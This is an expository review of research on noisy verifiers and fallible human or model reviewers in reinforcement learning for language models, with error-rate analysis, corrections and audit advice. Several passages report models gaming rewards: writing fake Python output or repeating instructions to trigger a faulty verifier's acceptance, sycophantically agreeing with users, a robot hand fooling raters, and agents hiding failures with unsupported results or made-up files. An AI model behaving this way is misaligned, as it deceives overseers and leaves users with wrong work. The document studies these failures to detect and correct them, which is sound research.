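The signs are as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a verifier that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that one reason is that failing models may write longer answers. The software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, so this would lower J further.

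The two settings with J = 0.3 show that the direction of the errors matters even when J is the same. The model improved more when the verifier missed correct answers than when it accepted wrong ones. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their long-run rates, but those rates predict the opposite order. The early part of the same equation explains the order better. At the original accuracy of 12.8%, it gives 52% of the clean speed when the verifier misses correct answers and 23% when it accepts wrong ones. The observed gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The match is only rough, because the equation also gives 52% for the setting with J = 0.7, where the observed figure was 73%.

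This experiment varied the error rates and kept the number of steps fixed. But each step brings newly marked answers, so the accuracy curve within a run also shows what happens as feedback accumulates. Accuracy kept rising in every setting with a positive J and fell when J was negative. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

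El Mansouri and colleagues ran similar tests on mathematics problems, also varying only the error rates. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and test | Correct marks | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
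| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At the error rates in the last column, one model lost 0.2 percentage points and another lost 27. Error rates alone are therefore a poor predictor of how much the errors will harm a training run, even when they are random and J is positive.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Real verifiers follow rules or habits, so the same kind of answer tends to trigger the same mistake. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise accurate verifier. They used it to train models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Over 500 steps, each model saw 32,000 different questions and wrote four answers to each. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on new questions.

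| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct marks | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
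| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic rejections caused delay, in which the model learned more slowly but ended near the clean result. OLMo, however, was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic rejections do less harm than systematic acceptances because a model can avoid them by writing differently. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so β was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some correct answers, so it would learn nothing in a subject where the verifier rejected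 everything.

If a verifier systematically accepts wrong answers of a certain kind, the model can earn the reward without solving the problem. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. All the answers in a group then get the same mark, which makes their advantage zero, so learning stops at a plateau.

The collapse with "python" resembles the bandit whose two warnings had different error rates. The actions are the model's styles of writing, and α is 1 for answers that contain the word and 0 for the rest. At the start, the verifier accepted about a fifth of ordinary answers and every answer containing "python", so training favoured the second style. The models began to write Python-like code and invent its output, which was usually wrong. Because few answers contained the word at first, α was close to zero over all answers and J was close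 to one, so a company that measured J before training would have approved this verifier.

"Certainly" caused only a plateau because the model could write the word and then do the arithmetic properly. To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated from correct marks. A positive value means that those answers are better than average. The researchers then trained OLMo repeatedly, each time with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed acceptance.

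| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase correlated with bad answers leads to collapse. With "reason step by", the model eventually repeated the instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase correlated with bad answers tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it. Phrases correlated with good answers lead to a plateau, whether common or rare.

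Making the trigger less reliable also helped. When "python" guaranteed acceptance in only 80% of cases, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, training was close to ideal.

### Near misses on one side of the truth

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the trained models, especially OLMo, did worse than with the full range. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

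Suppose a model's answers scatter around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 5% of the correct answer. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the correct answer, the model does best by aiming at the correct answer, and 95% of its answers pass, though answers closer than 10% earn no extra reward. If the verifier accepts only answers between the correct one and 10% above it, aiming at the correct answer gets 48% accepted. Aiming 5% too high gets 68% accepted, so this verifier rewards the model for aiming at the wrong value.

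These experiments varied the pattern of errors, not the amount of feedback. But each step used new questions, so the "python" runs also show true accuracy falling as marks accumulate. In the fraud stream, this harm was illustrated only by calculation. The main limitation is that the researchers chose the triggers by hand for a simple task. The results followed the same pattern across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

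### Wrong answers in the answer key

A verifier can also follow its rules perfectly and still make mistakes, because the reference answer is wrong. For that question it rejects every correct answer, so β is 1. It accepts a wrong answer only if it matches the wrong reference, so α is the share of wrong answers that match. Then

J = 1 − α − 1 = −α,

which is never positive. Since GRPO compares answers only within a question, a positive J over the whole data set gives no protection on this one.

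Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong labels by whether the model can produce them. If it can't, the label is inactive. The verifier then rejects every answer, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question (J = 0). If the model sometimes produces the wrong answer, the label is active, and training makes that answer more likely (J is negative).

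One experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the reference answers replaced by inactive labels, meaning text that the model was unlikely to write. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the labels replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. Inactive labels teach nothing, so raising their share from 10% to 50% reduced the number of useful problems from about 720 to 400. Accuracy fell because the model had less useful feedback, as it would with fewer correct labels.

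A model can improve on questions with wrong labels by learning from correctly labelled ones, since the same network answers them all. Yang and colleagues found that when half the labels were wrong, accuracy on the mislabelled questions at first rose about as fast as on the rest, then fell behind. Their theory requires that the model initially be more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label, and that what it learns from correctly labelled questions carry over to the mislabelled ones.

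### How much noise can training tolerate?

Researchers disagree about how robust RLVR is to marking errors. On one side, Lv and colleagues (2025) reported that performance fell little with up to 40% of marks flipped at random. Shao and colleagues reported that, on the standard MATH-500 test, a model trained only on incorrect reference answers scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct ones.

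Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both results. They examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the automatic comparison missed an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to compare them with the "incorrect" ones. They checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors in the final sample of 100. This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

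Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the remaining data than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other tests. The result was about the same as when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems after this training than before it.

| Study | Errors | How the researchers identified them | Loss compared with correct marks |
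|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Every reference answer supposedly wrong | Automatic comparison with one reference | Up to 5 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | The same data without the correct answers | GPT-5 Pro, automatic checks and manual samples | 9 points |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | One author corrected, another checked | 5 to 12 points |
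| Rad and colleagues | Random flips, J = 0.7 | Unit tests | 2.2 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Random flips, J = 0.7 | Reference answers | 1.8 to 12.8 points |

The findings are more compatible than the titles suggest, because the papers study different kinds of errors. Random flips leave J positive on every question, even when they change 40% of the marks. A wrong reference answer makes J zero or negative on its question. Zhu and Kang also object that random flips are unrealistic, since most verifiers in use follow fixed rules.

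The amount of noise matters too. Zhu and Kang's 9-point loss came from training on data with no correct reference answers. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Even the model trained only on wrong answers did better on its first attempt than it had before training. Their strongest evidence for practice comes from database queries, where the errors were real. They sampled 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used data set, and corrected 372 of them. Five models did worse when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one.

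Completely random reference answers did the most damage. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. Most such labels should be inactive, but dividing by the standard deviation may explain the damage, because it makes the updates from rare accidental matches unusually large. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match the random number, its advantage is +3.9, compared with +1 when half the answers pass.

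Zhu and Kang varied the kind and share of wrong answers but did not vary the amount of data. However, they stopped the random-answer runs after two passes through the data instead of three, because performance in trial runs had collapsed by the end of the second pass.

### Correcting for the error rates

Correcting the label to (mark − α)/J leaves the advantages in ordinary GRPO unchanged, because subtracting the group average removes α and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. Both El Mansouri and colleagues and Cai and colleagues point this out and change the method accordingly.

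El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct marks. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they use the corrected label directly. To estimate α and β, they set aside 20% of the problems, introduce mistakes into half of the correct answers, and check how the reward model marks the answers. The table shows the results with Dr. GRPO and existing reward models. The first two reward models marked answers to mathematics problems, and the third marked programs.

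| Reward model | α | β | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
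| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but it isn't clear that better marks were the reason. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the average still removes α, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. With AceMath-7B-RM this factor is 1.7, and the effect is much like raising the learning rate or weakening the KL penalty. In the tests with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction at α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, compared with 65.7% when trained on correct marks. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Another possible explanation is that the updates were too small in the run with correct marks.

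Some of the differences may also be chance. El Mansouri and colleagues tried the corrected label in ordinary GRPO, where they argue it should change nothing. One run reached 72.8% with the corrected label, compared with 76.5% without it. That 3.7-point gap is larger than several of the gains in the table.

The reward models' error rates also did not predict which one would train language models better. AceMath-7B-RM has a higher J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.59 versus 0.46), but without correction, both language models did worse when trained with it. One possible reason is that AceMath-7B-RM's errors depend on the answer.

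Cai and colleagues propose a correction that needs only β. An accepted answer gets the weight β, and a rejected answer gets β − 1. If β is 0.4, these weights are +0.4 and −0.6, and a correct answer passes 60% of the time, so its average weight is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A wrong answer's average weight is −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, and correct answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

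Researchers can estimate β, the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. If the model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 20 of them correct, the checker has rejected about 200 correct answers in total. Adding the 300 accepted answers gives about 500 correct answers, so β is about 200/500, or 0.4. This assumes that the accepted answers are all correct and that the model's judgments are reliable.

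Cai and colleagues report that the β-only correction and a version of the corrected label both came close to training with correct marks, and that the β-only correction was more stable under heavy noise. Their tests used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and varied the errors, not the amount of feedback. But when half the reference answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang found that the β-only correction and the other algorithms they tried did about as well as plain GRPO, and at least 3 points worse on MATH-500 than training on clean data. The correction assumes one β for all questions, but when the answer key has errors, β is 1 on some questions and close to 0 on others.

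### Replacing doubtful labels and adding correct marks

Yang and colleagues try to correct the reference answers during training with a method called online label refinement. For each question, the method tracks the model's most common answer. It replaces the reference answer with that answer if the answer's share of the attempts has been rising and it was the most common answer in more earlier rounds than any other.

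With 50% inactive labels, this method raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. With 10%, it made almost no difference (44.5% compared with 44.9%). Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. The method relies on the model's own majority answer, so it could replace a correct label when the model consistently makes the same mistake, and it can't check for this without clean labels.

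Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of occasional correct marks by switching to the true verifier at regular intervals. Using it in one step out of ten turned most plateaus into delays. It only slowed the "python" collapse at that rate, but using it in one step out of two stopped the collapse. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the true verifier's marks.

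### Learning only from rejections

Many quick checks have the opposite bias to the fraud reviewer's. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. The public tests supplied with programming problems never rejected a correct program, and they caught 82% to 91% of the wrong ones. But because the models got most problems wrong, the wrong programs that the tests missed still made up 20% to 67% of those that passed. When the models checked their own answers to olympiad problems, at least 95% of the answers they rejected were wrong, but so were about 45% of those they accepted.

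J is positive for the public tests, so with uniform errors GRPO should only be slower. Xu and colleagues argue that α won't stay constant, because the model learns to satisfy the partial checks. Their method, NOPO, therefore never rewards an accepted answer and only makes rejected answers less likely. Write r for a rejected answer's current probability divided by its original one. The strength of the push against it is proportional to

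2r^b / (1 + r^b),

where b is a setting. With b = 1 the push starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, which keeps the model from drifting too far. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group's answers that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the factor is 0.25. If none passed, there is no update, since the model would have no better answers to move towards.

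With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems across five tests after training with NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52.1%, 48.3% and 44.9%. NOPO's advantage depends on the number of attempts, as Qwen3-4B's results on a set of programming contests show.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
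|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 42.4% | 45.8% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

For a user who wants one good answer, GRPO is still much better here, despite the verifier's errors. The table doesn't show how much those errors hurt GRPO's results, because none of the methods compared had error-free marks, and GRPO can narrow the range of a model's answers even with a perfect verifier. Xu and colleagues did not vary the amount of feedback.

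Training only on rejections would be a poor choice with a verifier that errs like the fraud reviewer. At AceMath-7B-RM's estimated error rates, 29% of the rejected answers would be correct if the model were right half the time, and 78% if it were right 90% of the time. In the second case, most of the training would push the model away from correct answers.

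## What does this imply for feedback from people and from model judges?

People and model judges often make mistakes that depend on what they are judging. Many reviewers are more likely to approve bad work when it reads well or agrees with them. Training on their approval can therefore teach a language model to win approval without being right, and more feedback of the same kind makes this worse. As with verifiers, α is the share of bad answers that a reviewer approves, and β is the share of good answers they reject.

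### Why reviewers approve too much

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask a user to approve some of them. After many such requests, users stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and even experienced programmers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also prefer and trust chatbots that take their side. All these habits raise α.

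Some failures are also never recorded. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, users complain about 30% of the failures, and the company counts every task without a complaint as a success. The recorded success rate is then 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 88%. If the company releases any agent with a recorded rate above 80%, it would release this one, and more records would only make it more confident in that decision. Agents can add to the problem by hiding failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents did this with unsupported results or made-up files.

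If reviewers approved all wrong answers equally often, their feedback would still rank answers correctly on average, just as a bandit's feedback still ranks its options correctly when errors are uniform. But answers differ in how fluent they are and how much they agree with the reviewer, so reviewers may approve some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose a model's plain answers are right 70% of the time and its confident ones 60%. The reviewer approves every right answer, 10% of the wrong plain answers and 50% of the wrong confident ones. Plain answers then get 73% approval and confident ones 80%. A company that compared approval rates for 100 answers of each style would choose the more accurate plain style only about 12% of the time, and almost never with 1,000 of each.

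Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this could become a loop in which tired reviewers approve confident summaries, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then produces more confident summaries, which discourage careful review. Their position paper does not measure how strong the loop is.

### Measured error rates

This evidence indicates the direction of people's errors but not their size. Mitchell and colleagues give no values of α and β for human reviewers, so a company that relies on human reviewers would have to measure those values itself.

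Error rates have been measured for model judges, and the judges differ in whether they are too strict or too lenient. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. The paper's Linux results imply that the judge rejected 52% of successes and approved 25% of failures, which gives a J of 0.23. One possible reason it was more often too strict than too lenient is that a completed task may leave little visible trace on the screen.

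A strict judge can still approve mostly failed runs if successes are rare. The agent initially completed 28% of the tasks in a standard Linux test. If the judge's error rates were the same there, 57% of the runs it approved would be failures.

Among the reward models in the previous section, AceMath-7B-RM was too strict and RM-Mistral-7B too lenient. A tendency to agree with users can also produce a high α, even on very easy questions. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether users' answers to one-digit additions were correct. Before any further training, it accepted 47.4% of the wrong answers. A model of this size can normally do such sums, so it probably accepted them because it tends to agree with users.

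Reward models may share this tendency. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. They then used a separate reward model to choose the best of several answers to each prompt, and trained the models on those choices. The rate at which the models confirmed wrong answers rose by 1.5 percentage points on average and fell in only 2 of 20 runs. When they instead trained each model on its most likely answer, with no selection, the rate fell by 0.7 points on average. The difference is small, and the two methods also generated answers differently.

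Sumyk and Kosovan went on to train agents with their judge's verdicts. They estimated α and β for each operating system on a separate set of tasks, then replaced each verdict with its corrected label. The table shows the success rates of agents trained separately for each system.

| Test | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
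| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even uncorrected verdicts with a J of 0.23 improved the Linux agent considerably. This fits the argument that errors preserve the order of outcomes when J is positive. It is less clear why the correction helped, because for a single operating system it only shifts and rescales the rewards. As with Dr. GRPO, part of the gain may come from larger updates.

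### Training with weak supervisors

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when every stage of a model's training relies on an unreliable supervisor. They used small language models in place of fallible people:

1. They trained a small model on half of a data set with correct answers, then had it write answers to the other half. Many were wrong.
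2. They trained a second version of the small model to pick the better of two answers.
3. They trained a larger model to imitate the small model's answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.
4. They trained the larger model further on the second small model's choices between pairs of its answers. For this they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

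The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger models had 7 or 70 billion.

After fine-tuning, the larger models did better than the supervisors they had imitated, but worse than the same models trained on correct answers. DPO then improved performance little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. When perfect comparisons replaced the small model's choices, DPO improved the mathematics model, so the faulty comparisons were at least part of the problem.

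Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were perfect, but when they were unreliable, it let the model learn to satisfy the supervisor's mistaken preferences, and accuracy fell. A strong penalty prevented this but also prevented the large changes the model needed to unlearn the mistakes it had copied during fine-tuning.

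One result comes close to testing whether more feedback can do harm. After one round of DPO on the mathematics task, the model reached 32% accuracy with all the comparisons and 36% with only the 15% about which the supervisor was most confident. But the discarded comparisons were the least certain, so the two sets differed in quality as well as size, and the result does not show the effect of removing comparisons at random.

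Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the training answers. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one, and the new answers the supervisor prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the data set per round. Each round, the researchers train the original model again on the revised data, so they need no penalty to keep each new model close to the previous one.

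Refinement did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, but it beat fine-tuning by only a few percentage points. Performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of answers without asking the supervisor, which shows that the comparisons were essential.

They say that refinement improves the data as long as the supervisor chooses the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the new answer is better in half of the pairs. More generally, let s be the share of pairs in which the new answer is right and the old one wrong, among pairs where exactly one is right. The data improve only if

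s(1 − β) > (1 − s)α,

where β is the share of right new answers that the supervisor turns down and α is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Suppose s is 0.3 and the supervisor likes the polished style of the new answers, so β is 0.1 and α is 0.45. In 100 such pairs, the supervisor makes the right choice about 65 times. But it replaces 27 wrong answers with right ones and about 32 right answers with wrong ones, so the data get worse. In the experiments the models tended to write better answers than the ones they had learned from, which makes s larger and the condition easier to meet.

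Ye and colleagues also tried the method with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO. The results resembled those of the simulations with unreliable answers but reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still compare answers fairly well under time pressure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks on which people's comparisons are badly biased.

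### Labels from weaker and stronger models

An experiment by Africa and Mani gives a reason to check that replacing a weak supervisor with a stronger one actually helps. They studied consistency training, in which a model learns from its own answers after some procedure has picked or revised them. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, which it did 22.8% of the time. They then replaced some of the training answers with answers from another model. The table shows how the exploitation rate changed, averaged over five forms of consistency training.

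| Share of answers replaced | Replacements from an 8B model | Replacements from a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

These are presumably relative changes, since a rate of 22.8% can't fall by 39 percentage points. The smaller model's answers made the training more effective, while the larger model's answers almost cancelled its benefit. Africa and Mani suggest that answers from a similar model may suit the learner better, or that the smaller model's answers are more varied.

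The result can't support much, partly because it comes from one model and one kind of misbehaviour. The two figures in the first row differ by more than 5 points even though nothing was replaced in either case, so differences of that size may be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 8B source was the base model or the version tuned to follow instructions. Most importantly for label errors, the experiment did not measure how often either source was wrong, or in which direction.

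### Mistakes on a hidden group of cases

Overall error rates can look good while feedback is badly wrong on a small group of cases that nobody has identified. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyses such a problem mathematically. A learner asks for comparisons between answers. On a hidden share h of questions, each comparison favours one answer with probability 1/2 + ε, and on all other questions it is a coin toss. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answers are right on the hidden questions. A learner that guesses the wrong world loses an amount γ. The theorem states that after n queries, any learner must expect to lose at least

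(γ/4) × exp(−n × h × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε),

in the less favourable of the two worlds. With h = 1% and ε = 0.05, this is 20% of γ after 1,000 queries and 3% after 10,000. The bound shrinks as queries accumulate, so it shows that hidden cases make learning slow, not that more feedback is useless.

But the paper's definitions imply a stronger result than its proof does. Under the definitions, comparisons favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Since the better answer also differs between the worlds, the comparisons are the same in both. No number of queries could then tell the worlds apart, just as no number of fraud reports reveals how many frauds the reviewer misses. The proof instead assumes that comparisons slightly favour the better answer in both worlds.

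Gaikwad also proves that the obstacle disappears if an oracle flags the hidden questions. The learner can then reduce its expected loss to η with about ln(γ/η)/(2ε²) comparisons on flagged questions. When ε is 0.05 and η is 5% of γ, that is about 600 comparisons. At h = 1%, the learner would have to look through about 60,000 questions to find 600 flagged ones, but it would need comparisons on only those 600.

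This also assumes that the comparisons are weak but right on average. If they favour the wrong answer, a majority vote over flagged questions only confirms the mistake. The flag would still help auditors find the questions to check. To examine ten questions from a hidden group that makes up 1% of the total, a company would need about 1,000 random audits, but only ten with the flag. If it learned that comparisons in the group were worse than chance, it could reverse them.

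Some guarantees for oversight avoid the problem by assuming that the true outcomes can be observed. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that uses the actual loss from each action to adjust the agent's caution, keeping its long-run rate of harmful actions near a chosen target. If a reviewer who missed 40% of harmful actions supplied those losses instead, a recorded harm rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of 8.3%.

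### Do good models correct their raters' mistakes?

Researchers disagree about how much systematic human error matters for training. Optimists cite evidence that neural networks can learn well from bad labels. David Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks could learn to recognise handwritten digits even when wrong or random labels greatly outnumbered correct ones. Harris and colleagues describe the argument that a model already trained on a large part of the internet may do even better, because networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. If the model already has a clear concept of honesty, "be honest" may be a simpler explanation of the feedback than "be honest except where raters make mistakes".

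Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, support this view. Collin Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the strong model avoided some of its teacher's mistakes without seeing any correct labels, and Ye and colleagues found the same for written answers. According to Harris and colleagues, Burns's team also found that the strong model recovered more of the truth if it first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. This is consistent with the idea that familiar concepts help a model ignore errors.

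People's mistakes are often regular enough to be learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that a system that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn a distorted version of what people want, because the best prediction of their ratings includes their errors. In an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. Harris and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, arguing that "agree with the user" is a simple rule and fits a large share of the ratings.

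Networks tolerate heavy label noise only while the correct label remains the most common one, so the digit experiments don't show that a learner can tolerate raters' errors. Rolnick's networks could succeed with very few correct labels because the wrong ones were spread over many digits. When raters choose between two answers, every error falls on the same wrong option. If they prefer the flattering answer to a certain kind of question 58% of the time, the wrong label is the most common one for those questions, however reliable the raters are on other questions.

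A simple prior can still protect the model for a while, as a firm starting belief did in the fraud stream. Suppose a learner considers two rules, one that predicts raters will choose the more accurate answer 70% of the time and another that predicts they will choose the more agreeable answer 70% of the time. It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of accuracy. The rules disagree about only 5% of questions, but on those the raters choose the more agreeable answer 70% of the time. Each label on those questions reduces the natural logarithm of the odds by 0.34 on average, so about 20 of them, or some 400 labels in all, make the odds even. After that, labels on average favour the wrong rule. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, but at different amounts of feedback.

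Harris and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model about its raters. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes who is judging the answer, and users of the finished model describe a better judge than any in the training data. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from political articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant, with the slant stated in the prompt. When asked for unbiased writing, the trained model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without descriptions and 49.4% with descriptions assigned at random. But the original model, with no training on slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the method prevented a little less than half of the drop. The model that judged the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected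 the scores.

In the other experiment, the model checked users' answers to one-digit additions. It received a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s for wrongly accepting it, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, both verdicts earn the same average reward, so a model without information about s gains nothing on average by rejecting wrong answers. Without descriptions of the judge in the prompts, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after training, almost the same as before. When the prompts stated how easily the judge could be swayed, and the test prompts described a strict judge, the model accepted 21.6% on average. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

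The random descriptions gave no benefit in either experiment, so the benefit came from accurate information about the raters' bias. The corrected label needs the same information in numerical form. A developer who doesn't know how the raters are biased can't describe the bias to the model.

### Measuring the errors before collecting more

A company that relies on reviewers or model judges should measure both of their error rates, not just their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which measures α. Measuring β also requires known good answers. If a reviewer approves 40% of bad answers, an estimate from 50 planted errors will usually be within 14 percentage points of the true rate, and one from 200 will usually be within 7. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, since crude ones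 would make the reviewer look better than they are.

Next, the company should check whether the rates vary with the behaviour it is judging. It could compare confident and hesitant answers, long and short ones, and answers that agree or disagree with the user. In the earlier example of plain and confident answers, planting 25 errors in each style would reveal the difference almost every time. If the rates differ, each group needs its own correction.

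People's error rates can also change during a working day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the measures may lose their meaning once they become targets. Breaks and rotation reduce fatigue without any monitoring. Reviewers who gain nothing from approving an answer also have less reason to approve it without checking it properly.

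Auditing feedback should come before collecting more of it. In the example of the two styles, comparing approval rates on 1,000 answers of each style almost guarantees the wrong choice, while an audit of whether 100 answers of each are actually right leads to the better style about 93% of the time. Sumyk and Kosovan note that a judge's error rates can shift when an agent improves and starts to produce different results, so audits are worth repeating during training.

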